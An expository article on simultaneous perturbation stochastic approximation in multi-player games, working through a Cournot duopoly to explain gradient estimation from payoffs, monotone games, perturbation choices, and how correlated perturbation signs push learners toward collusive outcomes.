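# Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation in multi-player games: bias, variance and convergence

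## Games in which players see only their own payoffs

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is a method for finding the maximum of a function from noisy measurements of its value, without a formula for the function or its derivatives. James Spall introduced it in 1992 for problems with one decision-maker. It was attractive because it changes every coordinate at once in a random direction, and so can estimate the whole gradient from one or two measurements, however many coordinates there are. The method also suits games, where each player tries to raise a payoff that depends on what all the players do. A player can run SPSA using only their own payoffs, without knowing the rules of the game or who else is playing. But when everyone does this, each player's trial moves also change the other players' payoffs, so it is not obvious what the players are estimating or whether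 their choices will converge.

### Actions, payoffs and equilibrium

In a continuous game, each player i picks an action x_i, a number or vector, from a convex set (one that contains the line segment between any two of its points). Player i then receives a payoff u_i(x), where the action profile x is the list of all players' actions. Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018), in *Bandit Learning in Concave N-Person Games*, give two standard examples: firms choosing how much to produce, and bidders spreading a budget over resources such as bandwidth and server time. They assume that each payoff is concave in the player's own action, meaning that with the other players' actions fixed, the graph of u_i against x_i never bends upward. Any point where the graph is flat is therefore a maximum.

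The production game, which economists call Cournot competition, will serve as the running example in its smallest form. Two firms sell the same good in quantities x_1 and x_2, and the price falls by one for every unit that either firm puts on the market. After production costs each unit earns 12 − x_1 − x_2, so firm i's payoff is

u_i = x_i(12 − x_1 − x_2).

A Nash equilibrium is an action profile at which no player can gain by changing their own action alone. Gérard Debreu proved in 1952 that every concave game with closed and bounded action sets has at least one. Finding one requires the payoff gradient v_i, the derivative of player i's payoff with respect to player i's own action. For firm 1 this is 12 − 2x_1 − x_2, and for firm 2 it is 12 − 2x_2 − x_1. Stacking all the payoff gradients into one vector gives the game gradient v(x), which many authors call the pseudo-gradient. The prefix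 fits because each block of v is the derivative of a different player's payoff, so in general v is not the gradient of any single function.

At an equilibrium x*, no feasible change in player i's action increases the player's payoff to first order, so the payoff gradient satisfies ⟨v_i(x*), x_i − x_i*⟩ ≤ 0 for every action x_i available to the player. If x_i* is in the interior of the action set, the player can move in any direction and its opposite, so v_i(x*) must be 0. On the boundary, the gradient can be nonzero. For example, if firm 1 had capacity for only 3 units, it would produce all 3, its rival would produce 4.5, and firm 1's payoff gradient would still be 1.5. With ample capacity, the equilibrium is interior, and setting both gradients to zero gives x_1 = x_2 = 4. Each firm then earns 4 per unit, for a payoff of 16.

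The equilibrium condition involves only the derivative of each player's payoff with respect to that player's own action. It does not restrict the cross-gradient, the derivative of player i's payoff with respect to another player's action. In the duopoly, the derivative of u_1 with respect to x_2 is −x_1, which is −4 at equilibrium, so an extra unit from firm 2 lowers firm 1's payoff by about 4. Paying firm 1 a subsidy of 4x_2 would make this cross-gradient zero at equilibrium, but because the subsidy does not depend on x_1, it would not change the derivative of firm 1's payoff with respect to x_1, or the equilibrium. A zero cross-gradient at equilibrium is therefore something of a coincidence. A proof in *No Welfare Ties Between Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria* (2026) also perturbs cross derivatives while holding the players' first-order conditions fixed.

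Nonzero cross-gradients are also why equilibria tend to be inefficient. If both firms cut output from 4 by a small amount ε, each loses nothing to first order from its own cut and gains 4ε from its rival's. At outputs of 3 each, both earn 18 instead of 16. Dubey (1983) argued in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* that when payoffs are smooth, some other profile usually makes every player better off. Cross-gradients affect a player who learns from payoffs more directly, because at equilibrium firm 1's payoff is flat in its own output but steep in its rival's.

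### Gradient play and what players observe

If players knew their payoff gradients, they could simply follow them. In gradient play every player repeatedly takes a short step in the direction that raises their own payoff:

X_{n+1} = X_n + γ_n v(X_n).

X_n is the action profile at stage n, and the step size γ_n is the weight that players give to the new gradient. If a step would take a player outside the action set, the player moves to the nearest point in the set instead. Suppose both firms start at 1 with a step size of 0.1. Both payoff gradients are 9, so both firms move to 1.9 and then to 2.53, closing three tenths of the remaining distance to 4 at each step. If the firms start at (1, 7) instead, the gradients are 3 and −3, so the firms move to (1.3, 6.7) and close a tenth of the distance per step. Errors in the same direction shrink faster than errors in opposite directions, because opposite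 errors partly cancel in each firm's gradient.

Players have first-order feedback when they can observe v_i at the current profile, possibly with noise. The observation is usually assumed to be unbiased and to have a finite mean square. Drusvyatskiy, Fazel and Ratliff (2021), in *Improved Rates for Derivative Free Gradient Play in Strongly Monotone Games*, note that most work on gradient play with noise assumes at least an unbiased observation.

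To compute its payoff gradient, 12 − 2x_1 − x_2, firm 1 has to know both the demand curve and its rival's output. Under zeroth-order feedback, or bandit feedback, it knows neither and sees only the payoff from the output it chose. (The name "bandit" comes from slot machines, where a gambler sees only what the chosen lever pays.) Suppose firm 1 produces 3 units while firm 2 produces 4. Firm 1 earns 15 and should expand, since its payoff gradient is 2. A firm alone in a market where each unit earns 11 − 2x_1 would also make 15 from 3 units, but its gradient would be −1 and it should cut back. A firm cannot tell from one payoff which case it is in. Bravo and colleagues point out that bidders in an online auction are often in this position, because they may not know who the other bidders are or what the good is worth to them, and that some learners may not even realise they are in a game.

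*Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (Barakat, 2026) studies players with even less feedback, who learn only which of two actions they prefer while the other players' actions stay fixed. Because any increasing transformation of a player's payoff leaves these comparisons unchanged, players can learn the direction of a nonzero payoff gradient from them but not its length. Numerical payoffs also contain information about the length, but the player needs a way to extract it.

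### Stochastic approximation

The theory of extracting such information from noisy observations is older than its use in games. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experimenter who wants the point θ at which an unknown increasing function M takes a given value α. The experimenter can choose a level x but observes only a random response whose mean is M(x). Their procedure is

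x_{n+1} = x_n + γ_n(α − y_n),

where y_n is the response at x_n. They had bioassay in mind, among other uses. To find the dose at which half of all subjects respond, set α to one half and score each trial 1 for a response and 0 for none. After a response the experimenter lowers the dose by γ_n/2, and after a non-response raises it by the same amount.

Robbins and Monro took steps that shrink roughly like 1/n. The sum of such steps is infinite, so the procedure can cover any distance from a bad starting point, while the sum of their squares is finite, which limits the accumulated noise. For bounded responses and a nondecreasing M with positive slope at θ, they proved that b_n, the expected squared distance from x_n to θ, goes to zero. Expanding the square gives

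b_{n+1} = b_n − 2γ_n d_n + γ_n² e_n.

The term d_n is the average of (x_n − θ)(M(x_n) − α), which is never negative because M lies below α to the left of θ and above it to the right. The term e_n is the average squared distance of the response from α, and it is bounded. The pull toward the root is proportional to the step size and the noise to its square, so smaller steps reduce the noise more than the pull. Drusvyatskiy and colleagues start their convergence proof for games from the same expansion.

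An interior equilibrium is a root of v(x) = 0, so gradient play with noisy gradients is a multidimensional Robbins–Monro procedure. In *A Unified Stochastic Approximation Framework for Learning in Games*, Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher (2022) fit a wide range of learning rules, including payoff-only rules, into one Robbins–Monro template.

Robbins and Monro's experimenter, however, gets noisy readings of the very function whose root is sought. For a player in a game that would mean noisy readings of the slope, and payoff-only feedback supplies heights. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz dealt with this in 1952 for a single maximiser of a function f, by measuring on either side of the current point and taking the difference. As Broadie, Cicek and Zeevi, in *General Bounds and Finite-Time Improvement for the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm*, state it, the update is

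X_{n+1} = X_n + γ_n [f̃(X_n + δ_n) − f̃(X_n − δ_n)]/δ_n,

where f̃ denotes a noisy measurement of f and the query radius δ_n is the size of the trial move. (The distance between the two trial points is 2δ_n, so the fraction estimates twice the slope. This only rescales the step size.) Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved convergence in probability for strongly concave f under four conditions: δ_n goes to zero, the γ_n sum to infinity, and the sums of γ_nδ_n and of γ_n²/δ_n² are both finite. Steps of 1/n with query radii of n^(−1/3) satisfy all four. Two years later Julius Blum showed that one can drop the condition on γ_nδ_n. What remained was the cost. With d coordinates, differencing them one at a time takes 2d measurements per step, and it was this bill that Spall's random directions cut to one or two.

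The query radius matters because it affects both the bias and the variance of a gradient estimate. The bias is the average estimate minus the true payoff gradient. The variance is the expected squared distance of the estimate from its average. The expected squared distance between the estimate and the true gradient is the variance plus the squared length of the bias.

The duopoly shows both bias and variance when firm 2 holds its output at 4. At an output of 3, firm 1's true payoff gradient is 2. Its payoff is 15 at that output and 15.75 at 3.5, so the estimated slope is 1.5 and the bias is −0.5. Halving the trial move halves the bias. Measuring on both sides removes it in this case. The payoff at 2.5 is 13.75, so the slope between 2.5 and 3.5 is exactly 2, because the errors on the two sides cancel for a quadratic payoff. Payoffs of other shapes generally leave some bias, which shrinks with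 the trial move. If each payoff also carries independent noise with variance 1, the two-sided slope is a difference of two noisy numbers divided by 2δ, where δ is the size of the trial move, and its variance is 1/(2δ²). A single estimate from a very small trial move is therefore almost useless, since the variance rises from 2 at δ = 0.5 to 50 at δ = 0.1 and 5,000 at δ = 0.01.

### Strictly and strongly monotone games

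Good estimates of the payoff gradients are not enough by themselves, since in some games even exact gradient play fails to reach equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues recall a result of Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that rules out a universal fix: no uncoupled learning rule, meaning one in which players adjust without using each other's payoff functions, converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. Positive results therefore have to restrict the game, and the usual restriction is on how v changes from one profile to another. A game is strictly monotone if

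⟨v(x') − v(x), x' − x⟩ < 0 for all distinct profiles x and x'.

Let x be an interior equilibrium, where v is zero. Strict monotonicity then makes the inner product of v(x') with x' − x negative at every other profile x', so the game gradient there points at least partly back toward x. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that such a game has exactly one equilibrium, and that the players' strategies converge to it from any starting point under a continuous-time adjustment process.

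The pull may be very weak, though. With one player and the payoff −x⁴, the gradient is −4x³. The condition holds, yet at a distance of 0.1 from the maximum the gradient is only 0.004 in size. A game is strongly monotone if, for some constant ν above zero,

⟨v(x') − v(x), x' − x⟩ ≤ −ν‖x' − x‖² for all profiles x and x'.

Strong monotonicity guarantees a pull towards equilibrium that grows at least in proportion to the distance from it, which makes it possible to prove rates of convergence. Conventions differ across the literature. Bravo and colleagues use "monotone" to mean strictly monotone, while Mertikopoulos and colleagues also allow the inner products in a monotone game to equal zero. Papers in which players minimise costs, such as that of Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, reverse the inequalities.

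The duopoly is strongly monotone, and the check takes two lines. Let d_1 and d_2 be the differences between two profiles in the firms' outputs. The payoff gradients then differ by −2d_1 − d_2 and −d_1 − 2d_2, and the inner product is

−2d_1² − 2d_1d_2 − 2d_2² = −(d_1 + d_2)² − (d_1² + d_2²).

This is at most −(d_1² + d_2²), so the condition holds with ν = 1. No larger ν works, because the first square is zero when d_1 = −d_2, the direction in which gradient play was slow.

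The result depends on each firm's payoff gradient responding more to its own output (a coefficient of −2) than to its rival's (−1). Concavity does not ensure this. If the payoffs are instead x_i(12 − x_i − 3x_j), where j is the other firm, each payoff is still concave in the firm's own output, and there is still an equilibrium with equal outputs, now at 2.4 each. But at (2.3, 2.5) the payoff gradients are −0.1 and 0.1, so gradient play lowers the smaller output and raises the larger one. This moves the firms away from that equilibrium even though both know their gradients exactly.

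## How Spall's method estimates a gradient from one or two evaluations

SPSA's gradient estimate is easiest to understand with a single decision-maker, whose expected payoff depends only on their own choices. The decision-maker chooses a vector x of d numbers and observes y(x), the payoff f(x) plus random noise that averages to zero. We write g_k for the derivative of f with respect to x_k, and g for the full gradient.

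The finite-difference method of Kiefer and Wolfowitz perturbs one coordinate at a time, so it needs d pairs of evaluations to estimate a gradient in d dimensions. Spall (1992), in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation*, replaced these with a single pair, perturbing all the coordinates at once.

### One update, step by step

The decision-maker keeps a current point in memory, the pivot, and tosses a fair coin for each coordinate. The tosses form the sign vector Δ, whose entries are independently +1 or −1. At the pivot x, with query radius δ, the two-sided estimate of g_k is

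[y(x + δΔ) − y(x − δΔ)] / (2δΔ_k).

The numerator is the same for every k, and only the sign Δ_k in the denominator changes, so two evaluations are enough to estimate the whole gradient for any dimension d.

For an example, take one firm that makes two goods. The goods are partial substitutes, so each unit of good 1 earns 12 − x_1 − x_2/2 and each unit of good 2 earns 12 − x_2 − x_1/2. The firm's total payoff is

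f(x) = 12x_1 + 12x_2 − x_1² − x_2² − x_1x_2.

Its gradient is (12 − 2x_1 − x_2, 12 − 2x_2 − x_1), the same as the duopoly's game gradient, so the maximum is at outputs of 4 and 4. Suppose there is no noise and the firm's pivot is (3, 4), where the true gradient is (2, 1). With a query radius of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, one update goes as follows.

1. The firm tosses its two coins and gets, say, Δ = (+1, −1).
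2. It produces (3.5, 3.5) and earns 47.25, then produces (2.5, 4.5) and earns 46.25.
3. It divides the difference, 1, by 2δ, which is also 1. The result is the slope of the payoff along the direction Δ.
4. It divides this slope by each sign in turn, which gives the estimate (1, −1).
5. It adds the step size times the estimate to the pivot, which moves to (3.1, 3.9).

The firm then tosses the coins again at the new pivot.

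This estimate is poor, because the payoff rises with good 2 and yet the firm has cut its output of good 2. Had the coins come up (+1, +1), the two payoffs would have been 47.75 and 44.75, the estimate (3, 3) and the new pivot (3.3, 4.3). The other two sign vectors swap the trial points and give the same two estimates. The two estimates are equally likely, and their average is (2, 1), the true gradient. Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, describes the resulting path as bouncing around the path of steepest improvement. Because each step is small, errors in direction can cancel over many steps.

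### Why dividing by Δ_k isolates one derivative

When δ is small, the payoff at the first trial point is approximately

f(x + δΔ) ≈ f(x) + δ(g_1Δ_1 + … + g_dΔ_d).

At the second trial point the sum has a minus sign. Subtracting one payoff from the other removes f(x), and dividing by 2δ leaves g_1Δ_1 + … + g_dΔ_d, a mixture of all the derivatives. Dividing the mixture by Δ_k gives

g_k + Σ_{j≠k} g_jΔ_j/Δ_k.

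The first term is the derivative the decision-maker wants, and the sum is error from the other coordinates. In the example, the estimate for good 2 was −1 because an error of −2 was added to the true derivative of 1. But the signs are independent, so each ratio Δ_j/Δ_k is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and this error averages to zero.

Measurement noise adds the difference between two noise terms, divided by 2δΔ_k. This also averages to zero if the average noise does not depend on the signs. The higher-order terms that the approximation omits leave a small bias, proportional to δ² for a smooth payoff.

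### The one-sided and one-measurement forms

The one-sided estimate compares a single trial point with the pivot:

[y(x + δΔ) − y(x)] / (δΔ_k).

A one-sided estimate also takes two evaluations, but only one is new if the decision-maker has already measured the payoff at the base point. *Adaptive Stochastic Approximation by the Simultaneous Perturbation Method* (Spall, 2000) uses this in a version of SPSA that also estimates second derivatives. The two trial points of a two-sided estimate serve as base points for two one-sided estimates, each needing one further measurement. Four evaluations then give an estimate of the gradient and the whole matrix of second derivatives, in any dimension.

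In 1997 Spall went further and dropped the comparison altogether. The one-measurement estimate is

y(x + δΔ) / (δΔ_k).

A single payoff can contain information about a slope. If the payoff rises with x_k, it tends to be a little higher when Δ_k is +1 than when Δ_k is −1, so across many draws the positive estimates slightly outweigh the negative ones. Abdulla and Bhatnagar (2006) write out the expansion in *SPSA Algorithms with Measurement Reuse*. It has the same terms as before plus f(x)/(δΔ_k), which no longer cancels. They call this extra term a bias, although its average is zero because Δ_k is as often negative as positive. The term does add scatter to the estimates, often a great deal.

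The table lists all three estimates for the two-good firm at the pivot (3, 4), again with δ = 0.5 and no noise.

| Signs Δ | Payoff at x + δΔ | Two-sided estimate | One-sided estimate | One-measurement estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 47.75 | (3, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | (95.5, 95.5) |
| (+1, −1) | 47.25 | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (94.5, −94.5) |
| (−1, +1) | 46.25 | (1, −1) | (1.5, −1.5) | (−92.5, 92.5) |
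| (−1, −1) | 44.75 | (3, 3) | (4.5, 4.5) | (−89.5, −89.5) |
| Average | | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

All three columns average exactly to the true gradient here because the payoff is quadratic. The one-sided estimates for opposite signs average to the two-sided estimate, so they have the same mean but vary more. The one-measurement estimates are nearly 100 in size, while the true derivatives are 2 and 1. With a step size of 0.1, the first of them would move the firm from (3, 4) to (12.55, 13.55), far past the maximum. The firm would need a much smaller step size, and so more steps.

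In the 1998 overview, Spall recommends two measurements per gradient estimate in most cases, because they usually reach a given accuracy with fewer evaluations in total. The exception is a system that changes so quickly that two successive measurements no longer refer to the same function, a problem that a single measurement avoids.

Abdulla and Bhatnagar propose a compromise, which is to subtract the measurement from the previous step:

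[y(X_n + δ_nΔ_n) − y(X_{n−1} + δ_{n−1}Δ_{n−1})] / (δ_nΔ_{n,k}).

This still needs only one new evaluation per step, and most of the payoff's level cancels, but the estimate now contains the noise from two measurements. They show that in the long run their variant needs no more evaluations than Spall's one-measurement form if the squared payoff at the optimum exceeds the variance of the noise. The two-good firm earns 48 at its maximum, so the variant would need no more evaluations there unless the noise variance exceeded 2,304.

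### Which random perturbations work

The entries of Δ are usually random signs, but they can follow other distributions. Spall's main conditions are that the entries are independent, that each is symmetric about zero, and that each has a finite inverse moment, the average of 1/|Δ_k|. Spall's 2000 paper also assumes that the entries are bounded and that the average of 1/Δ_k² is finite. The estimate may have no mean if the average of 1/|Δ_k| is infinite, and its variance can be infinite if the average of 1/Δ_k² is infinite.

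Random signs meet this condition because 1/|Δ_k| is always 1. The uniform and normal distributions do not, because they produce too many values near zero. Suppose Δ_k is uniform between −1 and 1. Values between 0.1 and 1 in size contribute about 2.3 to the average of 1/|Δ_k|. Values between 0.01 and 0.1 are ten times rarer, but their inverses are ten times larger, so they also contribute about 2.3. Every further factor of ten adds the same amount, so the average is infinite. A decision-maker using uniform draws would occasionally divide by a tiny number and take an enormous step.

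A continuous distribution can still qualify if it stays away from zero. In a numerical example, Chen, Duncan and Pasik-Duncan (1999), in *A Kiefer–Wolfowitz Algorithm with Randomized Differences*, used values distributed uniformly over [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1]. A distribution can also include values near zero if they are rare enough to keep the inverse moments finite. Chen (2021), in *Theoretical Study and Comparison of SPSA and RDSA Algorithms with Different Perturbations*, considers one such distribution, with a U-shaped density proportional to the tenth power of Δ_k.

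Among all the permitted distributions, signs are the best in the long run. Sadegh and Spall, in *Optimal Random Perturbations for Stochastic Approximation using a Simultaneous Perturbation Gradient Approximation*, start from the approximate distribution of the error after many steps. It depends on the perturbation only through ξ², the average of Δ_k², and ρ², the average of 1/Δ_k². The expected squared distance from the maximum is then proportional to

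ρ²K_1 + ξ⁴K_2.

K_1 reflects measurement noise and K_2 reflects bias, and neither depends on the perturbation. The product ξ²ρ² is always at least 1, and it equals 1 only when |Δ_k| never varies. For values spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, it is about 1.17. If |Δ_k| varies, replacing the perturbation with random signs of a suitable fixed size keeps ρ² the same and lowers ξ², which reduces the error unless K_2 is zero. The best size depends on K_1 and K_2, which the decision-maker rarely knows. But δ and Δ enter the method only as a product, so choosing the size of the signs is equivalent to choosing the query radius.

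Sadegh and Spall tested this on a problem with ten variables, the inputs to an experiment for estimating a dynamic model. After 1,200 steps, perturbations of ±0.25 gave a mean squared error of 0.0052, against 0.0062 for values spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.3 on either side of zero. The size of the perturbations mattered much more than the shape of their distribution, since perturbations of ±1 gave an error of 0.1061. After only 10 steps, ±0.25 still had a lower error than the spread-out values, 0.0756 against 0.0789. The optimality result covers only long runs, and they left open which perturbations are best for short ones.

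### Spheres, Gaussian directions and single coordinates

Random directions predate SPSA. According to Chen and colleagues, Koronacki published a randomised Kiefer–Wolfowitz method in 1975 that drew directions uniformly from a unit sphere or cube. Koronacki gave conditions for its convergence and pointed out that random directions reduce the number of measurements. Chen and colleagues therefore say Spall "reintroduced" the idea. Spall's first version appeared in a 1987 conference paper on maximum likelihood estimation, five years before the full analysis.

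Directions from a sphere need a different formula, because their coordinates can be arbitrarily close to zero and dividing by them would be as dangerous as dividing by uniform draws. The solution is to multiply instead. For a random direction z, the estimate is

z[y(x + δz) − y(x − δz)] / (2δ).

When the estimate is formed by multiplying by the random perturbation z, its k-th entry is, to first order, g_kz_k² plus the terms g_jz_jz_k for the other coordinates j. This entry averages to g_k if z_k² averages 1 and the products z_jz_k average zero. Chen uses the name SPSA only for methods that divide by the perturbation's entries, and calls those that multiply by them random-direction stochastic approximation. The two are the same when every entry Δ_k is +1 or −1, because 1/Δ_k then equals Δ_k.

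Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny's gradient-free method uses Gaussian directions, in which each coordinate of z is an independent standard normal variable. The square of each coordinate averages 1, so the formula works unchanged, and coordinates near zero cause no problems when the formula does not divide by them.

In a 2005 paper on bandit optimisation, Abraham Flaxman, Adam Kalai and Brendan McMahan drew z from a sphere of radius 1. The squares of z's coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages 1/d, which makes the estimate too small by a factor of d. The decision-maker corrects this by multiplying the estimate by d. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, where Spall developed SPSA, lists their paper in its bibliography on the method.

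With signed basis vectors, the decision-maker picks one coordinate at random and moves only that one, up or down. This method also needs the factor d. The two-good firm would measure a slope of 2 if it picked good 1 and a slope of 1 if it picked good 2. Multiplying by d = 2 would give an estimate of (4, 0) or (0, 2), which again average to (2, 1). Unlike the method with signs, this one updates only one coordinate at each step.

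The choice between these directions has a limited effect on accuracy. Chen compares the errors of the two-sided methods after many steps with the same step sizes and query radii. Signs, Gaussian directions and directions from a sphere of radius √d all contribute the same amount of measurement noise, so the errors differ only because third derivatives of the payoff affect the bias differently. Signs give a smaller error than Gaussian directions when the payoff has no mixed third derivatives, and also on Chen's test function, a skewed quartic that does have them. The ranking can reverse when mixed third derivatives are large and offset the unmixed ones.

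In the literature on games, "SPSA" often means the sphere version. Bravo and colleagues use the name for an estimate in which each player draws z from the unit sphere, plays the pivot plus δz, and multiplies the resulting payoff by (d/δ)z. In *Learning in Time-Varying Games* (2018), Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues also use the name for their one-shot estimate. Both groups cite Spall's 1997 paper and Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan.

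In the Cournot duopoly, each firm chooses a single number. The unit sphere in one dimension consists of just −1 and +1, so the estimate of Bravo and colleagues is exactly Spall's one-measurement form. In higher dimensions the two estimates differ. A sign vector in d dimensions has length √d, so a player using signs moves δ√d from the pivot, whereas a player using the unit sphere moves δ. Comparing error bounds between the two literatures therefore requires converting the query radius first.

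### How much the method saves

According to Spall, with suitable step sizes and query radii, SPSA often reaches the same accuracy as coordinate-wise finite differences after the same number of steps. SPSA uses 2 evaluations per step instead of 2d, so the ratio of the total evaluations it needs for a given accuracy to the total that finite differences need tends to 1/d as both totals grow.

With finite differences, the noise in each coordinate of the estimate is the difference between two noise terms, divided by 2δ. The noise in SPSA is the same except for a random sign, so SPSA is no noisier per coordinate, even though all the coordinates share one pair of measurements. SPSA also has an additional error in each coordinate that comes from the derivatives in the other coordinates, which are all zero at the maximum. As the pivot approaches the maximum, this error shrinks toward zero, while the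 measurement noise remains.

By the same argument, SPSA's advantage is weaker far from the maximum, where the derivatives are large and so is the contamination. It is also weaker without measurement noise, because finite differences then give an almost exact gradient. The two-good firm would recover (2, 1) from four evaluations using finite differences, while SPSA would use the same four to take two rough steps. Spall notes that SPSA compares best with other methods when measurements are noisy.

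Spall derives the saving of exactly d for the step-size and query-radius schedules recommended in a separate guide to implementation. In general, the saving depends on these schedules, the shape of the payoff, and the distributions of the noise and of Δ. Spall concludes more broadly, partly from a 1997 comparison by D. C. Chin, that SPSA is asymptotically more efficient than finite differences in most practical problems.

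A simulation of wastewater treatment shows how many evaluations SPSA can save. Spall describes a neural network that controls a treatment process to keep water purity and methane output close to their targets. The network has 412 connection weights, so finite differences need 824 evaluations per step, while SPSA needs 2. After the first few steps the two methods were about equally accurate at each step, but over 80 steps finite differences used 65,920 evaluations and SPSA used 160. Finite differences improved faster at the very start, but their first two steps took 1,648 evaluations, about ten times as many as SPSA used in the entire run.

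In a real treatment plant, each of those evaluations would be an experiment that takes time and money. For traffic signals, an evaluation means observing traffic under a new set of timings. Spall estimates that adjusting the signals of a whole network one at a time would take years or decades, while adjusting them all together would take several months. When the evaluations are computations, SPSA saves computer time. On data from a field test that located buried objects by their electrical conductivity, SPSA converged in about 4 minutes on a 1990s personal computer, while finite differences would have taken 6 to 7 hours.

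## What happens to the estimate when every player perturbs at once

In a game, player i's payoff depends on coordinates that other players control, and those players are making trial moves of their own. Let X be the profile of all players' pivots, Δ_i player i's sign vector, and Δ the signs of all players stacked together. Suppose everyone plays X + δΔ in one round and X − δΔ in the next. Player i's two-sided estimate of the k-th entry of v_i is then

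[u_i(X + δΔ) − u_i(X − δΔ)] / (2δΔ_{i,k}).

Player i can compute this estimate from two payoffs and the signs of their own perturbation. The formula is the same as for a single decision-maker, except that the numerator contains the effects of every player's perturbation.

### How other players' moves enter

Suppose each player's action is a single number, and write c_ij for player i's cross-gradient with respect to player j's action. Moving every action by δ times its sign changes u_i by approximately δ(v_iΔ_i + Σ_{j≠i} c_ijΔ_j). Subtracting and dividing as for a single decision-maker gives

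v_i + Σ_{j≠i} c_ijΔ_jΔ_i,

because dividing by a sign is the same as multiplying by it. If actions are vectors, there is one such product for every coordinate of every other player, plus the usual error from player i's own other coordinates. The one-sided and one-measurement estimates contain the same cross-gradient terms. Curvature in the payoffs adds further terms that shrink with δ.

In the duopoly, firm 1's cross-gradient is −x_1. At pivots of 3 and 4, its payoff gradient is 2, so its estimate is 2 − 3Δ_1Δ_2, which is −1 when the firms' signs match and 5 when they differ. With a query radius of 0.5 and matching signs, the firms produce (3.5, 4.5) in one round and (2.5, 3.5) in the other. Firm 1 earns 14 and 15 respectively, so expansion looks unprofitable because its rival expands at the same time. With opposite signs, firm 1 earns 17.5 from the larger output and 12.5 from the smaller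 one, so expansion looks much more profitable than it is.

If the firms toss separate coins, the two cases are equally likely and the estimates average to 2, the true payoff gradient. More generally, when signs are independent across players, each product Δ_jΔ_i is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the cross-gradients drop out of the average whatever their size. Player i does not need to know them, or even how many opponents there are. The cross-gradients still add scatter, and unlike a single decision-maker's errors, this scatter persists at the solution. At the duopoly's equilibrium, firm 1's estimates are −4 and 4.

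This first-order result holds as long as the signs of each pair of players are uncorrelated. The smaller terms contain products of three or more signs, and some of these average out only if the signs are fully independent. Bravo and colleagues take independence for granted in a footnote, but it deserves more attention because without it the players can converge to the wrong point.

### Correlated signs in the duopoly

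Suppose both firms run the same software and start its random number generator from the same default seed. Their signs are then identical in every round. To cover this case and milder ones, let ρ be the correlation between the firms' signs, which is the average of Δ_1Δ_2. The signs match with probability (1 + ρ)/2. What the firms learn follows from a direct derivation, which is specific to this example and is not a published theorem about SPSA. Replacing the product of signs by its average, firm i's average estimate is

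12 − 2x_i − x_j − ρx_i = 12 − (2 + ρ)x_i − x_j.

This is exact for any query radius because the payoffs are quadratic. With suitably shrinking steps, the firms settle where both averages are zero, each producing 12/(3 + ρ).

| Correlation ρ | Rounds in which signs match | Output of each firm | Payoff of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 6 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 4.8 | 11.52 |
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
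| 0.5 | 75% | 3.43 | 17.63 |
| 1 | 100% | 3 | 18 |

When their perturbations have the same sign, both firms expand or contract together. Each firm attributes the whole fall in the price to its own expansion, and the firms end up at the cartel output, which maximises their combined payoff. When the perturbations have opposite signs, total output is the same in both rounds, so the price doesn't change. Each firm therefore acts as if it had no influence on the price, and both expand until the price equals cost.

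When ρ = −1, both firms' estimates are 12 − x_1 − x_2, so they make identical updates and the gap between their outputs stays constant. They reach 6 each only if they start with equal outputs. Starting from 1 and 7, they would end at 3 and 9, where the price also equals cost. For any ρ above −1, the average updates pull the firms to the same point from any starting outputs.

Even a weak correlation matters. If the signs match in 60% of rounds, ρ is 0.2, and each firm produces 3.75 and earns 16.875, which is 44% of the way from the Nash profit to the cartel profit. Shrinking the query radius δ does not reduce the error ρc_ij, because the error does not depend on δ. Collecting more data does not reduce it either. The firms see no sign of the error, because their estimates average to zero at the resting point.

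### Correlated price experiments

Economists call this kind of outcome a conjectural variations equilibrium, a concept Arthur Bowley introduced in 1924. Each firm chooses its best action given a conjecture about how much its rival's action changes when its own changes by one unit. A conjecture of zero gives the Nash equilibrium, and a conjecture of ρ gives the point where the duopoly settles. The traditional objection to the concept is that it attributes beliefs to firms without explaining where they come from. Correlated perturbation signs make firms running SPSA behave as if they held such beliefs, although they hold none.

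Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, proved a result of this kind for sellers who set prices. Each seller makes small trial moves around its current price for a batch of periods, fits a straight line to its own demand, and then moves part of the way to the price that would maximise revenue on that line. When sellers see only their own prices and demand, and demand meets certain stability conditions, prices converge to a conjectural variations equilibrium. A seller's conjecture is the covariance of the two sellers' trial moves divided by the variance of its own trial moves. For random signs that variance is 1, so the conjecture equals ρ.

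Light and Wang's sellers fit regressions, whereas SPSA players follow gradient estimates. But Light and Wang argue that the mechanism does not depend on regression, since any rule that learns a marginal effect from the same data can include the effect of rivals' accompanying moves in its estimate. The duopoly derivation applies that argument to quantities instead of prices.

They also find that if every seller observes all its rivals' prices and includes them in the regression, prices converge to the Nash equilibrium even when the trial moves are correlated. Observing only some rivals' prices can turn a conjecture negative when all the pairwise correlations are positive, which may push prices below the Nash level. A player who sees only their own payoffs cannot make either correction and has to rely on the trial moves being independent.

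Sellers' experiments can be correlated even if the sellers do not conspire. Light and Wang point to shared repricing software, platform limits on how often sellers can update prices, and events such as Black Friday. In one of their models, a shared program makes all its clients more likely to try the higher price in some periods than in others. Suppose such a program gives each duopolist a 70% chance of a positive sign in half of the rounds and a 30% chance in the rest. The signs then match 58% of the time, ρ is 0.16, and output settles at about 3.80 instead of 4.

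Correlation can develop even between algorithms that share nothing. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two firms that each used an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which picks the price with the highest optimistic estimate of profit. This algorithm is deterministic except when breaking ties, so two firms with similar data tend to try the same prices at the same time. The Nash price was 0.40 and the joint-monopoly price was 0.80. After two million periods, the median price was 0.47 when profits were noisiest and 0.75 when they were least noisy.

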